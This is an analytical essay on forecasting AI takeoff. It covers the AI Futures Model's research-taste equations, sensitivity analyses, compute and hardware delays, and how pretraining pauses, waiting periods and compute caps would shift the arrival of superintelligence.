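The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced the *AI 2027* forecast with one set of equations covering the whole path from current AI to superintelligence. Research effort is the product of taste and the rate at which a company runs experiments:

R = T · X

dS/dt = R · S^(1−β)

Here T is taste, S is software efficiency and β, as before, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. X is the rate of experiments, which combines coding labour with computation in the CES form.

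In the model's first stage, AI automates coding. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, until AI becomes an Automated Coder. To estimate how much effective compute this takes, the December version extrapolates METR's measurements of AI's time horizon. A time horizon is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The developers must guess what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, and their guesses have ranged from one year to 130 years.

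In the second stage, AI takes over choosing experiments. The model assumes that the best human researcher in a thousand gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average of everyone who remains. This average therefore rises slowly while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and faster once AI makes most of the choices. The stage ends when AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher.

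The third stage goes from fully automated research to superintelligence. Because compute limits the number of experiments, at this stage better research taste helps more than faster coding.

### When taste alone is enough

Suppose that a company has automated all its research and that its computing power and coding speed stop growing. Only better taste can then speed up progress. In the model, taste rises as a power m of effective compute, which now grows only through better software, so T is proportional to S^m. The rate of progress is then proportional to

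S^(1 + m − β)

Software efficiency grows at an accelerating rate if m is larger than β, that is, if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The developers call this a taste-only singularity. The ratio m/β has the same role as r in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, and its threshold is also one.

With the median inputs of Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, m is about 0.25 and β is about 0.32. A tenfold improvement in software then makes research taste 1.8 times better, but the next tenfold improvement takes 2.1 times as much research effort, so progress slows by about 14%. Each doubling of AI's speed-up of research takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the last, or 1.2 times at these values.

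The median case therefore has no taste-only singularity, but 38% of the simulations do. In 17%, progress accelerates at least as strongly as in the *AI 2027* forecast.

Takeoff can also be fast without a taste-only singularity because companies in the model keep adding chips. Doubling the computation used for training improves taste by about 19% at the median inputs, and more computation for research lets companies run more experiments. The *AI 2027* forecast left out this growth in computation, so its takeoffs were more often either very fast or very slow.

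The developers had no measurements of AI's research taste, so they estimated m from how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability on other measures. Most of the difference from the *AI 2027* forecast comes from this estimate.

The model must also extrapolate far beyond human ability. It assumes that each standard deviation of taste multiplies the value of an experiment by about 1.5. If a separate limit did not slow the growth of taste at high levels, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would choose experiments nearly 50 times as valuable as that researcher's. A survey with 12 responses roughly supported the constant multiplier within the human range, but it provides no evidence about levels far above that range.

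One reader of the model objected that researchers get their taste from experience with experiments, which loses value as the field moves on. If so, a company that is short of experiments would also find it harder to improve its AI's taste. The equations link taste to effective compute without accounting for how many experiments the AI has learned from, so they may overstate the likelihood of a taste-only singularity.

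### What moves takeoff and what moves arrival

The developers call their sensitivity analysis "basic". The main sliders on the model's website control the five inputs that matter most for the arrival of an Automated Coder and for takeoff. The inputs that most affect arrival differ from those that most affect takeoff.

The arrival date depends most on whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier than the last. It is also very sensitive to how fast the horizon doubles now and to the horizon that an Automated Coder needs. Takeoff duration is most sensitive to the taste slope, which sets how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows. Six other inputs can also stretch takeoff beyond 6.5 years:

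- AI's taste when it first becomes an Automated Coder
- the difference in taste between median and top human researchers
- how fast software efficiency was growing in 2024
- how much a tenfold cut in computation for experiments slows research
- how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour
- how far AI must surpass the best researchers before it also matches top experts in other fields

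Three of these seven inputs directly concern taste, counting the slope. The input for unlimited coding labour is on the list mostly because its range is wide.

The inputs that set the arrival date can also change how long takeoff lasts, mainly by changing when it begins. A user noticed this after adjusting how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets. Takeoff lasted 2.7 years when each doubling was 10% easier than the one before, and over four years when all doublings were equally hard.

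One of the developers suspected that the later start was responsible, since companies add computation more slowly by then. To test this, the developer delayed the Automated Coder in two ways:

| Change | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of the horizon gets only slightly easier | January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| The horizon starts with a doubling time of 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |

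Takeoff lasted the same amount of time in both cases, which supports the explanation. These inputs can also change how efficiently AI writes code at the start of takeoff, but the developer guessed that slower growth in computation matters more.

### The spread of takeoffs

With Lifland's inputs, 26% of simulations go from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and 43% in under three years. The median is about five years. As with Davidson's results in 2023, Lifland's own forecast differs from the model's output. Lifland gives a 30% chance that takeoff takes less than a year and a 60% chance that it takes less than three.

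Most of this adjustment affects takeoffs of one to three years, whose probability rises from 17% to 30%. Besides the possible shift towards research that needs less computation, the main reason is that the model leaves out AI's work on designing and making chips and its effect on the wider economy. These take longer to affect progress than better software does, so they add little to the chance of a takeoff of under a year. But if software progress is too slow for a quick takeoff, they could still bring superintelligence within three years.

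Lifland thinks unknown errors in the model probably make its takeoffs too fast, but that the omitted hardware and economic effects matter more. This is plausible for the slowest simulations, some of which do not reach superintelligence until after 2100. It is harder to judge for takeoffs of about three years, because nobody has shown how quickly AI could expand chip production.

In the model, takeoff tends to be faster when superhuman coding arrives early. Among the simulations in which it arrives in 2027, 35% accelerate more strongly than the *AI 2027* forecast did at its median inputs, about twice the share among all simulations. One reason is that some inputs make automation more useful both before and after superhuman coding arrives. The developers also assumed that if AI's coding improves quickly, its research taste probably does too.

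Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the developers, doubts this relationship. If powerful AI arrives late, companies may have built up an enormous stock of chips, which would make takeoff extremely fast. The first methods to reach the necessary ability may also waste a lot of computation, leaving easy improvements for AI to find. Davidson similarly found that a narrow FLOP gap can delay AGI and still shorten takeoff, so in both cases a long wait is weak evidence that takeoff will be slow.

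### How an assumed curve set the date

The shape of the time-horizon curve was also a problem in an earlier model, which the AI Futures Project used in *AI 2027* to forecast when superhuman coding would arrive. This forecast is separate from the takeoff forecast. A computational physicist examined the model, in which the forecasters had split most of the probability about equally between exponential growth in the time horizon and a faster curve, where each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

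If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings on the faster curve take

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, however short it is at the start. If superhuman coding needs a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours, a curve that starts at 15 minutes reaches this level after 37 months. A curve that starts at 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter, reaches it only eight months later. If doublings took a constant time, the shorter starting horizon would delay superhuman coding by more than 13 years.

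Another reader tried this change in the published simulation. The median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026. Because of the assumed curve, AI's current time horizon, the best-measured input, had almost no effect on the earliest forecasts.

The forecasters also gave no uncertainty range for the 10% figure, which the critic found to be one of the most influential numbers in the model. A sensitivity analysis that varied only the inputs with ranges would have missed its influence.

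Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication and accepted some of its points. A revised version of the model included an uncertainty range for the 10% figure. Lifland also agreed to withdraw one argument for a faster-than-exponential curve, which was based on shrinking delays between training AI and releasing it. Lifland still disagreed with the critic about method, and the AI Futures Model kept such a curve in its median case.

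The developers argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. Its time horizon will then be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. The argument is sound if we accept their definition of a time horizon, but it does not show when the curve turns upwards or how sharply, and the arrival date depends on both.

METR points out that the input can still move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049 in the new model. With Kokotajlo's original inputs, replacing the faster curve with an exponential one delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Keeping the exponential curve but using the shorter doubling time of about four months seen in recent data brought the date forward to 2030.

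At Lifland's median inputs, the AI Futures Model predicts superhuman coding five years later than the *AI 2027* forecast did. About two of those years come from new input estimates, including slower growth in computation and staff. The other three come from changes in how the model represents research. The old version ignored the growing difficulty of software research, left out computation for experiments, and overestimated how much AI would help in the years before superhuman coding. A programming error caused part of that overestimate.

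Kokotajlo thinks disagreements about how to model takeoff currently matter more than evidence about individual inputs. The history of the arrival forecast supports this view.

### The updates of 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed forecast arrival dates much more than forecast takeoff speed. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update attributes the earlier dates mostly to faster growth in AI's time horizon. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one after seeing how well the newest AI could code. Small changes to his other inputs made his forecast takeoff only slightly faster.

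A later update in 2026 reduced the model's dependence on the time horizon. The AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI's help. In a simplified version, the uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimates a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

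We can test this version one input at a time, using other figures from the same update:

| Input changed | Time until an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Current uplift of 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 months |
| Current uplift of 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 months |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32, as in the full model | 25 months |

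The current uplift has the largest effect, partly because estimates of it differ so much. The new method's results still vary widely, but it is an improvement because researchers can measure uplift now, while they can't observe the future shape of the time-horizon curve.

The group also forecast arrival from AI companies' revenue. Estimates from the time horizon, coding uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which made the developers somewhat more confident. The agreement is only modest support, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had looked at the results of the simplified uplift model before setting the inputs for uplift.

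Two changes in the later update directly affected takeoff, in opposite directions. The developers began to simulate the training of the leading AI system, because a company must train a new system before it can benefit from better algorithms. This made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Davidson and Houlden, by contrast, had found that retraining had almost no effect.

The other change made AI's research taste improve faster. In preliminary results from a research taste test prepared by P-Zero Research, an outside group, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised the taste slope and the assumed advantage of top researchers over median ones. Brendan Halstead, who contributed forecasts for the first time, chose higher values for both. Kokotajlo's slope was already the highest of the three.

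If β stays at 0.315, the December equation shows what these values imply for a taste-only singularity:

| Forecaster | Taste slope | Top researchers' advantage | m | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7× | 0.25 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, later 2026 | 2.3 | 4× | 0.29 | 7% longer |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35× | 0.36 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4× | 0.38 | 11% shorter |

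(The calculation changes only the two taste inputs and keeps Lifland's December values for everything else.)

The developers' estimates of taste therefore fall on both sides of the threshold. Better measurements of taste could settle part of this disagreement, but tasks with checkable answers may be easier for AI than choosing a research direction whose value nobody will know for months.

Halstead also adjusted the model's takeoff lengths, measured here from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To allow for AI's work on hardware, Halstead gave each simulation a maximum takeoff length of two years, five years, ten years or no maximum, with equal probability. This halves the chance of a takeoff longer than five years and cuts the chance of one longer than ten years by three quarters, whatever the other inputs are. To allow for unknown delays,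 Halstead set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations. The forecast's probability of a slow takeoff therefore depends largely on a judgment about hardware that the model's sensitivity analysis does not test.

### Simpler models and their rankings

The rankings of inputs by their effect on arrival partly match between Kwa's simplified model at METR and the AI Futures Model. In both, the arrival date depends heavily on how growth in capability translates into automated work. The other leading input in Kwa's model is β. Kwa's model does not use the time horizon or allow faster-than-exponential growth in it, so it lacks the input that most affects arrival in the AI Futures Model.

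In Kwa's deliberately conservative model, AI never automates quite all of AI research, and the remaining human work limits overall research speed. Even so, the median date for 99% automation is in 2032. Raising β to 0.9, near the top of its range, delays this only to 2034. Changing the automation assumption alone delays it past 2036 only if AI must become more than 37 times as efficient to go from doing 50% of research tasks to doing 73%.

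A commenter thought the model's probability of 99% automation before 2040 was implausibly high. This is probably due in part to how Kwa sampled the inputs. Each has firm upper and lower limits, and Kwa sampled the main assumptions independently, so a simulation rarely combines a very high β with very slow automation.

The relative importance of labour and computation has little effect on Kwa's results, because both grow quickly. This finding does not apply to a software intelligence explosion, in which only labour grows. Kwa's model also has no separate input for research taste. METR therefore presents it as a model of arrival, and it gives no takeoff ranking to compare with the taste slope's high rank.

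In the takeoff half of the AI Futures Model, Lifland's median case uses a β of 0.315, close to the bottom of Kwa's range of 0.3 to 1. The AI Futures Project calls its estimate of how well research translates into better software "fairly aggressive". At a β of 0.65, the middle of Kwa's range, and with Lifland's December estimate of taste, each doubling of AI's speed-up would take about three times as long as the last. Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model measure research input differently, so their values of β are not strictly comparable. But the difference is large enough that uncertainty about β could matter as much as uncertainty about taste.

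Forecasters also disagree about how much faster labour speeds up research before AI has good research taste. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that overall AI progress would double if research staff worked about 5 times as fast. It puts the speedup needed in the AI Futures Model at about 8 times, and takes Anthropic's statements to imply about 40. If progress rises as a constant power of labour speed, staff working ten times as fast would make progress 2.7 times faster under Redwood's estimate, 2.2 times under the AI Futures Model and 1.5 times under Redwood's reading of Anthropic's statements. The largest of these speedups would shorten the early part of takeoff, when AI has automated coding but people still choose most of the experiments.

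## Starting compute, hardware delays and pauses

When AI takes over a company's research, the company's stock of chips limits how many AI researchers it can run and how many experiments they can do at once. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses both effects to argue that the United States, with about nine times as much AI computation as China, has room to slow down. Parrack argues that as AI improves, a lead in chips increasingly becomes a lead in research speed.

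Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from Greenblatt that shows why:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computation^0.45

When people do the research, nine times as much computation makes progress 2.7 times as fast. Once AI does all of it, the extra computation also runs nine times as many AI researchers, so progress is nine times as fast.

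Adding researchers helps much less if the number of experiments stays the same. An appendix to *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that about 20,000 people double software efficiency every two years, and that a company might run 10 million AGIs soon after training the first. If progress depended only on labour, the next doubling would take a day or two. Greenblatt's equation gives 24 days if computation for experiments is fixed.

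### Starting with more chips

Davidson and Houlden's simulation does not vary the number of chips, but the effect can be calculated from its equations. A company that starts with twice as many chips has twice as much AI labour and twice as much computation for experiments. Because of the parallelisation penalty (λ = 0.6), its progress is only about 1.5 times as fast. The table shows the effect on takeoff from fully automated AI research to a superintelligent AI researcher.

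| Chips at full automation | Takeoff duration |
|---|---|
| Half as many | 3.3 years |
| Default | 2.2 years |
| Twice as many | 1.4 years |
| Ten times as many | 6.5 months |

(All other inputs are at Davidson and Houlden's medians.)

Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to software research, not on the number of chips. The proportions in the table hold for any elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments, because extra chips increase both together and neither becomes scarcer. The time in the last row is probably too short, since some experiments can't start until others have finished.

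Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI down by capping the share of computation that a company spends on making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. For a company that spends 64% before the cap, as in their example, Greenblatt's equation implies that research would slow to about half its speed if the cap reduced only experiments, and to less than a quarter if it also reduced AI labour in proportion. The same cap therefore slows research more when AI does more of it.

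Growth in compute can also make AI look more useful than it is. METR estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that companies have a strong incentive to give researchers more compute when they become more productive, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below 50%. If Anthropic added compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still an indirect cause of the rest of the acceleration.

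### Why better chips arrive late

In the FTM, a jump in yearly spending on hardware research takes a long time to matter, because progress depends on cumulative spending. Suppose yearly spending has been growing at 5% and suddenly starts growing at 17%. The growth rate of cumulative spending is yearly spending divided by the total so far, which is still 5% on the day of the change. It then rises slowly:

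| Years after the change | Growth of cumulative spending | Growth of FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 25% |
| 3 | 7% | 35% |
| 5 | 8% | 42% |
| 7 | 10% | 49% |
| 10 | 12% | 59% |
| Eventually | 17% | 85% |

(Each doubling of cumulative spending gives five doublings of FLOP per dollar.)

Cumulative spending starts growing faster than 10% a year after a little over seven years in this calculation and after about eight in Davidson's. FLOP per dollar rises about fivefold over the first five years. It would have risen 3.5-fold if spending had not changed, and 70-fold if cumulative spending had grown 17% a year from the start.

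In the report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson said this forecast might be a little slow. Yearly spending could more than double at once and then grow more slowly, though hardware researchers might not use that much extra money well.

The FTM includes a delay between hardware research and the production of the best chips, because manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade their factories or build new ones.

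Davidson's ranking of the most important inputs does not include this delay, and his summary gives no figure for its effect on takeoff. The calculation with human investment alone gives a rough answer for the default gap of four orders of magnitude (OOMs), between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them:

| Assumption about hardware | Takeoff duration |
|---|---|
| Cumulative spending grows at 17% at once | 5.0 years |
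| Yearly spending doubles at once, then grows at 17% | 6.1 years |
| Yearly spending grows at 17% (default) | 7.6 years |
| Default, and designs take an extra year to reach production | 7.8 years |
| Default, and designs take an extra two years | 8.1 years |
| Yearly spending keeps growing at 5% | 8.9 years |

(Software grows at 31% a year and spending on chips at 22%. The largest run's rising share of the world's chips supplies one OOM.)

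Each extra year between design and production adds only about three months, because software and the number of chips keep growing in the meantime. The slow build-up of cumulative spending matters much more, since removing it would save 2.6 years. The calculation assumes the change in spending happens just as takeoff starts. In the FTM it happens earlier, at wake-up, so part of the delay is already over by the time takeoff starts.

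*Takeoff speeds report* points out that the parallelisation penalty lengthens the delay. With an exponent of 0.7, growth in FLOP per dollar takes ten years instead of seven to reach 50%, which adds about four months to takeoff.

AI's work on chip design could make production delays matter more. In the median results of Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis, the doubling time for FLOP per dollar is 2.7 years at five years before full automation, 1.2 years at two years before, and about four months at one year before. Much of the improvement therefore comes near the end of takeoff, and longer production lags would delay some of it until after takeoff ends.

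It also takes time to make more chips of an existing design. Davidson pointed out that nobody could have spent $100 billion on AI chips in 2022, when Nvidia's yearly revenue from data centres was about $10 billion. Anyone who tried would have had to buy chips much less suitable for AI.

The FTM may exaggerate this limit. In the model, AI concentrates on software and chip design but not on building factories or getting more out of existing ones. AI increases chip production only by making the whole economy grow faster. For example, if AI raises world economic growth from 3% to 5%, growth in spending on chips rises from 22% to 24%. Davidson calls this assumption conservative, because companies would probably direct AI towards chip production when demand was so high.

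### Fixed and growing hardware

With the number of chips fixed, takeoff depends entirely on software. Davidson estimated in 2023 that, in this case, software progress would have about a 65% chance of accelerating after AGI. His median guess was that it would keep accelerating until AI did 100 to 1,000 times as much useful work per operation (2 to 3 orders of magnitude).

If chips keep increasing, progress can continue even when software alone would slow down. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, with returns to software research (r) below one, software eventually settles at a growth rate of

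λ / (β − αλ) × the growth rate of computation

where α is the weight of labour in research. With r = 0.7, λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, software grows 4.7 times as fast as computation. If computation doubles every year, software therefore doubles 4.7 times a year, slightly faster than the four doublings a year that Davidson and Houlden estimate for recent progress. Growing hardware thus prevents a stall, but it does not by itself produce a takeoff much faster than recent progress.

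This is why the AI Futures Model gives fewer extreme results than the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast, which held hardware fixed. The newer model's median takeoff from superhuman coding to superintelligence is longer, but in 38% of its simulations takeoff is at least as fast as the older forecast's median. The AI Futures Project found that in some slow simulations the intelligence explosion fizzles out, and AI reaches superintelligence only after companies add more computation.

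A large stock of chips and fast growth in chips have different effects. Suppose companies have ten times as many chips when AI research becomes fully automated, but their software is only a tenth as efficient. They can run the same number of AI researchers as they could with fewer chips and better software, but those researchers have ten times as much computation for experiments, and more of the easy software improvements remain. At Davidson and Houlden's median inputs, software would at first improve about 3.5 times as fast.

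This supports Kokotajlo's suspicion that a late takeoff could be very fast, although a later start lengthened takeoff in the AI Futures Model. The larger stock of compute helps most in a short takeoff, while slower compute growth has more time to affect a long one.

Slower compute growth can also delay the start of takeoff. The AI Futures Project lowered its projections for the leading company's compute and staff in 2025, which moved its forecast date for superhuman coding later by about a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats compute as the only input to research. In its model, halving compute growth eventually halves software growth too, if the returns to research stay constant.

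The AI Futures Model leaves out AI's work on chips, which Lifland expects to matter mostly in slower takeoffs. Davidson expected AI to automate much of hardware research years before AGI, so the world's computing power might already be growing very quickly when AGI arrived. But he gave reasons this might not happen, including the need for physical experiments and delays in putting AI to use.

### A six-week pause

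In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he explains that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment.

In the AI Futures Project's simulations, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and thinks it is slightly too low.

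The effect is small mainly because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas with their existing models, and the run that starts in January can use what they discover. The company loses only the extra help that a newer model would have given them. The estimated two to three days is 5% to 7% of six weeks, about what one would expect if that help made research 5% to 7% faster and nothing else changed.

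The company can also keep improving its existing models through post-training, the later stages of training that teach a model to do useful work. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think post-training alone could plausibly turn existing pretrained models into AI that fully automates AI research. If so, even a much longer pause in pretraining might not prevent takeoff from starting.

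These assumptions could be wrong. If researchers can learn what works only by training very large models, they will discover less during the pause, and the delay could be closer to six weeks. The estimate also covers only the pause in pretraining. A comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which could slow progress further.

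Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with the simulation, because a delay can cost a company much of its lead over its rivals while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives.

### Later starts and slower takeoffs

A pause can postpone the start of takeoff without making takeoff slower. Suppose AI would reach the lower capability level in March and the upper level two years later. A pause delays the lower level until September, but researchers keep improving algorithms, which lets AI catch up afterwards and reach the upper level on the original date. Takeoff then lasts 18 months instead of 24.

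Larsen and colleagues call such unused progress an overhang. They expect almost any method of slowing AI down to create one. If a company limits training runs, it builds up unused algorithms, and if it moves chips from research to customers, it can later move them back. The overhang matters less if the limits stay in place or the company lifts them gradually.

Waiting periods have a more lasting effect. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop its successors, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. The AI Futures Project simulated both waits, assuming they apply throughout takeoff. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest model to estimate how much a wait would delay superintelligence.

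| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

(The first two delays are medians from Lifland.)

These policies both postpone takeoff and lengthen it. With a 14-day wait, about half of the four-week delay comes before AI fully automates its own research and half comes afterwards. (This is only approximate, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference.)

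The delay grows because using older AI slows a company more when progress is fast. If AI's research speed doubles every six months, a company that uses two-month-old AI works about 20% more slowly than it otherwise would. If the speed doubles every two months, the company works 50% more slowly. The company never stops completely, which is why Gould and Bostock find a delay of only four months.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect a cap on research compute to slow progress immediately, but a deployment lag to help more over the long term. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two.

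Extra safety research need not slow takeoff. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. New capabilities arrive on the same dates if the company takes the extra compute for safety research from customers, but takeoff ends later if it takes that compute from capability research.

In Gan's baseline scenario, taking computation from customers early reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. In this model, slowing takeoff therefore adds little to safety once customers have given up some computation. Lifland, by contrast, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress.
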